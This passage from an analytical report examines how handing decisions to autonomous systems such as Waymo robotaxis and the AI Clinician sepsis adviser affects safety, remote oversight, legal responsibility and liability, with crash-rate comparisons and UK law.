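In the second row, the total number of mistakes more than triples even though the machine makes none. To prevent an increase, the driver would have to fail in less than 3% of difficult situations. In the third row, the driver is just as bad at taking over, but the total falls because the machine handles most of the difficult situations itself. Whether partial automation helps therefore depends on how many difficult situations are left to people and how much worse people become at handling them, neither of which can be inferred from a good record in ordinary traffic.

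People often have little time to take over because a machine may detect its limits late. Uber's system could give plenty of warning before the car left the mapped area, since the edge of the map was known in advance. It could not warn in time about a woman whose path it had predicted wrongly, because the same faulty prediction indicated no emergency. In an open context, many limits are hidden by the system's own errors, as when it mistakes the flooded dip for an ordinary wet road.

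Not every handover is urgent. If a car stops safely before it requests help, a person can have minutes rather than seconds to decide what to do, and remote assistance relies on this extra time.

### Help from a distance

A robotaxi usually keeps control while a remote assistant answers its request for help. The assistant doesn't have to brake in time, but the scene can change before the answer arrives. A cyclist at 20 km/h moves 11 metres in two seconds. The assistant also sees only what the cameras show and hasn't been following the traffic. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who step in without a feel for the process. The assistant in Michigan who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus was working within these limits.

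Waiting for an answer is safe only if the car can safely stay where it is. A shuttle at the kerb can wait for several minutes, but one in the middle of a junction blocks traffic. Staffing also matters, because operators can share a few assistants among many cars only if the cars need help at different times.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its service as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

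Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well, but at about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of them.

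Some later accounts exaggerated these figures. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing (SFCTA, 2026) reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although company representatives declined to give the ratio at the hearing, according to SFCTA. A rough calculation shows how such a ratio can be ample on most days and hopeless on one. If N cars share c assistants who are all busy, and each answer takes s minutes, then

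*average wait = N × s ÷ c − s − time between an answer and the car's next request*

Suppose that 800 cars share all 70 assistants and each answer takes one minute. If each car asks for help half an hour after its last answer, about 26 assistants are busy at a time, and hardly any car has to wait. If every car instead asks again after two minutes, because most traffic lights on its route are out, the average wait is 800 ÷ 70 − 1 − 2, or about 8.4 minutes. Cutting the answer time to 15 seconds would reduce the wait to about 36 seconds. The intervals and answer times are invented, but they show why staffing levels based on independent requests are inadequate when many cars need help for the same reason.

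The effects reached people who had nothing to do with the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, probably mostly on hold. The backlog in handling requests from the cars for guidance had spread to the hotline for people trying to move them.

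SFMTA accepts that the power cut itself did much of the harm and that the city's records can't fully separate its effects from those of the driverless cars. The large majority of that day's emergency calls didn't involve driverless cars. SFMTA also thinks its count misses many incidents because staff were too busy to report them.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports this view, since the cars coped for several hours before the requests overwhelmed the staff. Suspending the service didn't immediately clear the streets, and reports peaked afterwards, between 6 and 8 p.m. The hotline problem had also occurred during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

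Better staffing would not solve every problem. Pictures from the power cut show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if each assistant handles one car's request and nobody looks at the whole street. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't receive a reply however many assistants are on duty.

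Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them there. The marking shortens the queue by returning decisions to the cars. This is probably an improvement at dark signals, which the cars usually handled well, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. It would help less in an earthquake, which could block streets, damage signals and cut connections at once, because the cars would then need help with problems other than dark signals.

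### A doctor with an adviser

AI Clinician advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, and the doctor has the final say. Burton and colleagues argue that this authority may mean little. To check a recommendation, the doctor has to work out the right treatment independently, so the system saves little work. If the doctor accepts the recommendation without this check, the system is no longer merely advisory.

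The system generally recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than the patients in its data received. A doctor who sees an unusual recommendation can't tell from that alone whether it is a better treatment or a mistake. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for plant operators. If designers install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who monitors it has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

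Checking a computer's advice also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A busy doctor has a reason to skip the check, particularly after a long series of sensible recommendations.

A doctor can sometimes check a recommendation without repeating all the work. AI Clinician uses only data in the electronic record, and it considers the patient's current state but not their history. Some fluid losses never enter the record, and the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. A doctor at the bedside could quickly catch that mistake. A brief examination is much less useful when the recommendation depends on a subtle pattern in 48 variables, which is when the system might detect something the doctor would miss.

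Burton and colleagues base their dilemma on analysis, without a trial of how doctors use the system. The system's advice is hard to test. The developers compared its recommendations with past treatment decisions, which meant modelling doctors as if they, like the system, considered only the patient's present state. A direct test would compare the results of following the advice with those of ordinary care, but doctors and nurses may be unwilling to give a dose they consider unwise. If they override the system whenever they disagree, the trial can't show what would have happened to those patients had staff followed its advice.

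## Who answers for harm when no person made the decision?

Suppose AI Clinician recommends a harmful dose and a doctor reasonably follows it. According to Burton and colleagues, the doctor may not have been negligent, even if a colleague who gave the same advice would have been. If the patient has no good claim against the software's maker either, the patient bears the loss.

Who answers for harm also affects how much harm occurs. A company has more financial reason to prevent injuries if it, rather than the victims, has to pay for them. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else bears the cost. In their example, a seller guarantees the safety of a drone but hides the fact that it often loses navigation. The buyer flies it over a parade, and it lands on a flute player's head. Morris and colleagues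 don't count it as moral hazard if the seller discloses every known defect and sells the drone "as is", because the buyer then accepts the risk. But the flute player would still be hurt, and she never accepted that risk. Pedestrians around a driverless shuttle haven't accepted its risks either.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is to blame for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. An attendant who looks at a phone and lets the hospital shuttle hit someone meets both conditions.

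*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to fairly take responsibility for them.

Transferring decisions to the machine weakens the control condition. When the shuttle drives on towards the woman with the laundry trolley, nobody chooses to continue. Its engineers chose the training data and braking rules months earlier, and they intended the shuttle to stop for people. An unpredictable operating domain weakens the knowledge condition, because the engineers could not foresee every scene the shuttle would meet. They may not even know what they would want it to do in some scenes, such as when it could get round an obstacle only by crossing a solid white line. A learned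 classifier weakens the knowledge condition further, since even experts may be unable to explain its mistake afterwards.

Part of the gap is older than autonomous systems. Porter and colleagues note that anyone who delegates a task, even to another person, risks a result they didn't want, and that many people contribute to any modern machine long before it hurts someone. They think machines that keep learning in use add a new difficulty, because such machines can drift from the design that engineers tested, and investigators may be unable to tell a design error from a learning error. This is less of a concern for a robotaxi fleet whose cars all run the same release. Waymo, for example, could trace its first school-bus fault to a particular update.

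Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that designers and operators don't need to foresee a particular accident to be responsible for it, because they know that the machine will sometimes fail and choose to deploy it anyway. For example, a driver who speeds through fog is to blame for hitting a cyclist, even if the driver did not know the cyclist was there. Similarly, a company that sends a driverless shuttle into an open environment knows that the shuttle will meet situations nobody anticipated.

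Evidence from real accidents supports much of this argument. Uber knew that people crossed the road in Tempe away from crosswalks, and most of Waymo's recalls concerned conditions its engineers knew about. In such cases, people knew and controlled enough to be answerable for at least part of the outcome.

Blame is harder to assign when a company took every reasonable precaution. Suppose its shuttles injure half as many people as human drivers would, and one shuttle hits someone because of a condition that no competent team would have found. The company accepted a risk, but accepting a reasonable risk isn't usually blameworthy. Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap can reply that this is an accident, like a collision caused by a driver's first, unforeseeable seizure, and that nobody deserves blame. The disagreement is then about whether someone must be to blame for every serious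 harm from a machine's decision. Victims can receive compensation either way, because civil law can make someone pay without finding them at fault.

Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap during design. Engineers, ethicists and lawyers would judge difficult scenarios, such as breaking the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, then revise those judgements and their wider principles until the two agreed, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. For the shuttle, the team might decide in advance whether it may cross a stop line to let an ambulance through. The designers would then have more control over what the shuttle does, and a record of the discussion would show who had accepted which risk. The method can't settle scenarios that nobody raises, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address responsibility for events after the design phase.

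### The liability gap

Burton and colleagues use English law to show how replacing an employee with a machine can leave a victim without compensation. If the shuttle has a human driver who negligently hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue both the driver and the driver's employer. Under the rule of vicarious liability, the employer is liable for the negligence of its staff in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

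A driverless shuttle isn't a legal person, so it can't be negligent, and its operator can't be vicariously liable for it. An injured pedestrian could still argue that the operator chose, maintained or monitored the shuttle carelessly. But an operator that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been at fault.

That leaves the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but Burton and colleagues identified several obstacles for a victim:

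- The Act probably doesn't cover software unless the maker supplies it on a physical medium, which is a problem when updates arrive over the internet.
- A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and this is hard to argue if it met the official safety standards.
- The maker isn't liable for a defect that arose after it supplied the product. If electric scooters reach the city two years later, the maker may say that the shuttle was sound when it left the factory.
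- The maker also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have enabled a producer to discover the defect.

The victim could sue the manufacturer for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the manufacturer should have foreseen the risk. This gets harder to prove as the system's surroundings become less predictable.

An invented example shows how the gap can increase risk. An operator is choosing between a driver and a machine. All the harm in the table is the kind an employer would have to pay for if an employee caused it.

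| Yearly cost per shuttle | Human driver | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | £50,000 | £47,000 |
| Harm to other people | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | £55,000 | £57,000 |
| Operator's cost if it pays for all the harm | £55,000 | £57,000 |
| Operator's cost if it pays for 30% of the machine's harm | £55,000 | £50,000 |

If the operator has to pay for all the harm, it keeps the driver. If the liability gap lets it avoid paying for some of the harm, it saves £5,000 by choosing the machine, even though the machine does twice as much harm and the victims are left with £7,000 of losses.

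Burton and colleagues propose that liability law should be "tech neutral", so that it neither encourages nor discourages a new technology that is as risky as the old one. They want Parliament to treat the machine as a person solely to make its user liable, as an employer would be. A court could then ask whether the shuttle's behaviour would have been negligent in a human driver, without having to explain the classifier's output. This test works well for the woman with the trolley, since a careful driver would have seen her. It is less clear how a court should judge a task that no person has done, such as weighing 48 clinical variables at once.

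They prefer this to stronger claims against manufacturers, which would still leave operators with a reason to replace staff with more dangerous machines. They also warn against giving victims new claims that wouldn't exist if a person had caused the harm, because this could keep a safer machine off the road.

Parliament had already found another solution for cars. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer liable to people injured by a car that was driving itself. Victims can claim from the insurer, which can charge more to cover a model with a bad record and so pass some of the cost back to those who buy and build it. This relies on motor insurance being compulsory. The Act doesn't cover hospital software, so it doesn't help the patient in the AI Clinician case.

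### Blaming the nearest person

A person can also receive too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the operator of the Uber car in Tempe.

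The Tempe prosecution fits the pattern in part. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the dead woman's relatives within two weeks of the crash, so the company did pay. But only the operator was prosecuted, although Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and braking had left her as the only safeguard.

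However, the operator had more control than the term suggests, since she could have braked at any time. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for watching television instead of the road. The case is a better example of one person bearing all the criminal blame for a failure that several parties helped cause than of someone being blamed for a failure she could not prevent.

Morris and colleagues are more sympathetic to her. They suggest that the car's reliability led her to trust it with her safety, and they consider it unreasonable to expect people to recognise an untrustworthy machine just because someone has told them to. They describe their paper as speculative and have no direct evidence of what she was thinking. But their point matters for prevention, because prosecuting an operator may lead others to put their phones away but can't make them stay attentive for hours to a car that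 hardly ever fails. Only the company can change the shifts, the alerts or the braking software.

### How British law divides responsibility

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves much of the responsibility from the person in the car to a company. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which answers for how the vehicle drives. In its guide to the Act, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the law firm CMS expects this entity usually to be the manufacturer or developer. The government can issue a notice against a company that breaks its obligations if road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance" as a result. It can also suspend an authorisation, urgently if necessary, and the Act includes a procedure for cases where the company no longer exists.

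The "user-in-charge" is a person who could take control while the car drives itself but isn't doing so. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, and keeps some of that protection after a late takeover. Suppose the car steers towards stopped traffic and the user grabs the wheel one second before impact. The user isn't guilty of an offence that results from the car's earlier behaviour unless their own driving in that last second also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

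The immunity covers the manner of driving but not the user's own condition or qualifications, so it gives no protection against a charge of being drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user chooses to leave parked illegally, and it doesn't apply if the user has tampered with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it shouldn't.

The most important limit on the immunity is that it generally ends when the car has issued a transition demand, a request to take control, and the set transition period has run out. The law then treats the user much like a driver who has let go of the wheel. The user can therefore still take some of the blame at the moment when they are least prepared. An exception applies if the harm results from the car breaching certain authorisation requirements.

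In court, users have to prove that they were in charge rather than driving, and normally also that no transition period had run out. The best evidence will often be the car's records, which a company may hold. The immunity could therefore be of little practical use to users who can't get those records.

If nobody in the car can take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road without either a driver or this licensed oversight commits an offence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

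Most of this is not yet in force. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government was still asking for evidence on users-in-charge, insurance and sanctions in December 2025, when it published *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. From 7 January 2027, new rules will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. This matters for blame because a driver who believes such marketing might expect an immunity that doesn't exist.

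The part of the Act on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026 and allows driverless trials. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by September. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed that no fully driverless passenger service had yet started in Europe.

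London's first robotaxi service runs under different rules. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles.

| Arrangement | Person in the car | Who answers for the driving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hire | A licensed driver, ready to intervene | The driver | In use in London |
| User-in-charge | Someone able to take control | The authorised entity, with exceptions | Expected in 2027 |
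| No user-in-charge | Passengers or nobody | The authorised entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey | Expected in 2027 |

Under the private hire rules, the driver stays legally responsible even while Wayve's software is driving. This gives the driver a strong reason to watch the road. It also puts the driver in much the same position as the operator in Tempe, who had to supervise a machine that usually needed no help. The 2024 Act's immunity wouldn't protect either of them, because it applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves.

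## Has handing over decisions made outcomes safer so far?

Waymo's robotaxis injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do in the same cities. Nobody has comparable evidence for most other autonomous systems, and even Waymo's record is too short to show whether its robotaxis cause fewer deaths.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

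The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Approximate Waymo count | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
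|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| Anyone was reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| An airbag went off in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 0.05 (0.02–0.08) |

A rate ratio of 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate taken as exact because it is based on billions of miles. They account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark.

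Choosing the wrong unit could produce such an error. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

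The most recent peer-reviewed study on Waymo's page (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that an earlier study by the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction is now 82% over nearly forty times that distance, so the early result wasn't due to chance.

Waymo's airbag crashes appear to have become rarer. Waymo reports 34 in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 46 in the later miles, or 0.23 per million. Better software may explain the fall, though the mix of cities and the counting methods may also have changed. A bad software release that lasts a few weeks would also hardly change an average pooled over so many miles.

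### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report far smaller incidents than human drivers do, including a car scraping its underside entering a parking lot. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged from the remaining descriptions whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes for only 22% of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

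Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police there record fewer minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are. Waymo's injury comparison, which shows a 90% reduction in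 San Francisco, supports this explanation.

Insurance claims offer a different check, because people who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a financial reason to file them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Musselwhite (2024), in *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*, reports that Waymo had only nine property damage claims, so the 88% reduction could plausibly be from about 77% to 95%.

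None of this evidence is fully independent of Waymo. IIHS chose its own methods but used the company's crash reports and mileage. It couldn't calculate crash rates for other operators because none of them volunteered their driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 of the police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but their safety can't be judged from those counts without the mileage. The industry's best evidence therefore comes from a company that chose to publish its data, and it would be a mistake to apply it to other operators.

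### Which crashes become rarer

Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for almost half of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 of these injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Waymo also had 7 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 93, and 2 injury crashes involving no other road user instead of 72. Of all the types of injury crash, Waymo reports the smallest reduction for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169.

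Waymo can't prevent many of those front-to-rear collisions, because another driver runs into its car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS results, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% figure is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

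Jang reached a similar result for several operators without using mileage data. Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers are in each role equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the driverless car struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Excluding the dominant operator barely changed the estimate, but it made the interval too wide to conclude much about the smaller companies.

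Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which makes its record look worse than its driving. But both its figures and the human benchmark leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit only each other, Waymo's crash rate doesn't change.

### How far could bias explain the difference?

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crashes per mile aren't enough for a valid comparison, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the geography and the operational design domain. Three of the possible distortions are large enough to test with arithmetic.

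The comparison with human drivers depends on a correction for unreported human crashes, which comes from national data and may not fit these cities. It also depends on the choice of streets. The adjusted human injury rate Waymo uses is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. Much of the variation in Waymo's reported benefit therefore comes from differences in the human rate.

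The third is that robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. In Jang's injury comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the 167 driverless crashes, 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger on board, and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

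| Change to the injury comparison | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Every Waymo crash as likely to injure someone as one with a passenger | 1.04 | 3.77 | 72% |
| Phoenix's human rate used for every city | 0.67 | 1.95 | 66% |
| All three together | 1.04 | 1.33 | 21% |

The last row is deliberately unfair to Waymo, because San Francisco's crowded streets are more dangerous than Phoenix's and human drivers leave some crashes unreported. The third row is rough, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, speed and time of day. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

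Waymo's use of newer vehicles explains little of its reduction in claims. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with recent models, the reduction fell from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injuries.

The effect of companies writing their own crash descriptions is harder to allow for. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Although the model was instructed to ignore fault, its answers still followed the slant of the text. The descriptions also omit facts. Of 512 crashes where the official form named a police agency, the model classed 237 as not reportable, from descriptions that didn't mention the police.

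IIHS's researchers also relied on descriptions written by the companies, so they may have missed some reportable crashes. If they found only half of Waymo's, its rate would double to 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS's Teoh noted that it isn't clear whether the injury levels in the federal reports follow the scale police use. Waymo avoids this problem for serious injuries by requesting the police reports, but it marks a case as unknown until the report arrives, so its count of three could rise.

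Other differences limit where the result applies. The five cities have hardly any snow, and analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's flood restrictions also keep its cars off some roads that human drivers can still use. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. That average is the right benchmark for estimating how robotaxis change the number of injuries in a city. Beating it doesn't show that a Waymo car drives better than a sober, attentive person, and Waymo says the mileage data needed for that comparison are not readily available.

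### Have the cars driven far enough to judge deaths?

Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate. At the national death rate used in the RAND study, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's three crashes with serious or fatal injuries could include anywhere from zero to three fatal crashes, so the count is consistent with either a large improvement over human drivers or no improvement.

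Even with no deaths, the fleet would only now be approaching the 275 million miles that the zero-failure calculation requires. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach a billion in early 2030. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance. Five or fewer deaths in the fleet's billion miles would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the national average.

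Waymo has simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had, so they would not include new kinds of fatal mistakes by the software.

### Supervised driver assistance

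The results for driverless cars don't apply to Level 2 systems, which rely on a supervising driver. Evidence on how those systems affect safety is thin. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash data for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. *IIHS Praises Automatic Rear Braking While Condemning Partially Automated Driving*, an article in The Truth About Cars, reports that they found no tangible safety benefit from partial automation, but calls the conclusions largely speculative. The result also may not hold for current systems, because the cars are old.

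Having a trained safety driver in an automated car doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated test cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed about as often as cars driven by people. However, the test cars were still in development, and California required companies to report crashes with any amount of damage.

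Automatic emergency braking has a better record. According to Waymo's page, it reduces crashes in which the equipped car runs into the one ahead by about 50%. With emergency braking, a person drives and the system catches some of their mistakes, whereas with partial automation the system drives and the person has to catch its mistakes.

### What crash rates leave out

Many of the failures that led regulators to act against Waymo barely affect its crash rate. The company reported no collisions linked to its 2025 school-bus recall or its November 2026 closed-lane recall, and its crash-rate comparison excludes freeways.

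A violation without a collision can still be dangerous, because a child may step out from in front of the next bus. But to judge the autonomous cars fairly, we also need to know how often human drivers commit the same violation. In the January incident in Austin, four other cars passed the school bus before the Waymo car did.

Counts of robotaxi crashes also leave out delays to emergency services, such as the ambulance held up during the San Francisco power cut. If a stationary robotaxi contributes to a patient's death by delaying an ambulance, the death isn't counted.

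Crash rates per mile also don't show whether people travel more. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This reasoning is faulty because the effect depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Robotaxis have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so total injury crashes fall if more than 18% of robotaxi miles, including empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. If nearly all the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the total would rise. A taxi service seems likely to exceed the 18% threshold easily, so Waymo is probably right that its service won't increase crashes overall.

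Rare failures that affect many cars at once are harder to judge from average crash rates. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. A shared fault would cancel that benefit in a single day if it caused an injury crash in nearly one in five of the 4,488 cars the company recalled in November. Nothing close to this has happened. But the cars all faced the same storms, updates and network failures, so their 271 million miles provide much less evidence about the risk of such a day than about ordinary driving.

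A new hazard can exist even while total injuries fall. Suppose that driverless cars cause one serious injury in every 100 million miles through a mistake no alert person would make, such as driving on with someone underneath. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, this would add about three serious crashes to the three they have had, for a total of about six, compared with 58 for human drivers. The cars would still be much safer on average, but engineers would have a new hazard to remove.

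### A comparison from aviation

A much narrower transfer of authority has taken place in fighter aircraft. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot is about to run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

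The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness during hard turns. This is a count of rescues, not a crash rate, but a rescue is easy to attribute to the system when the pilot was unconscious and the plane was diving towards the ground.

This environment is far more predictable than a city street, because hills don't move and engineers can survey them in advance. The system also leaves nearly every decision to the pilot and acts only when waiting longer would probably be fatal. It could still fail to avoid a new radio mast that is missing from the map.

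## How can risk be kept acceptable while some hazards remain unknown?

A radio mast missing from a map is easy to add once somebody notices the omission. Until then, the people responsible for a machine have to limit the harm that unknown hazards can do. They can make the machine's surroundings more predictable or return some of its decisions to a person, but either change usually makes the machine slower, more expensive or less useful. They also have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

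### Restricting the domain

Restricting how a machine operates makes its surroundings less unpredictable by reducing the number of situations it can meet. The European Union took this approach in its March 2026 rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits such cars to 30 km/h and requires the maker to set a top speed that suits the car park. The car must also avoid colliding with anything that is in its path, crosses it or cuts into it. If a car takes half a second to process what it detects and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 2.2 metres from 10 km/h. Between rows of parked cars, where a child can step out at close range, makers can therefore meet the requirement only by having the car drive very slowly.

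Even in a car park, somebody has to decide in advance what an automated car might meet. The maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place this object behind curves and near the top and bottom of ramps. A crawling toddler might be smaller than this object, in which case the tests wouldn't show whether the car would react. The rules also require a process for assessing planned changes to the car park, but this doesn't cover unplanned changes such as a burst pipe.

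The cost of this restriction is obvious, since a car approved only for parking can't take anyone to hospital.

### Detecting departure from the domain

Restricting a machine to certain conditions protects people only if the machine can detect when it has left them. A rain sensor can detect rain, but designers also want a warning about conditions they didn't list. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

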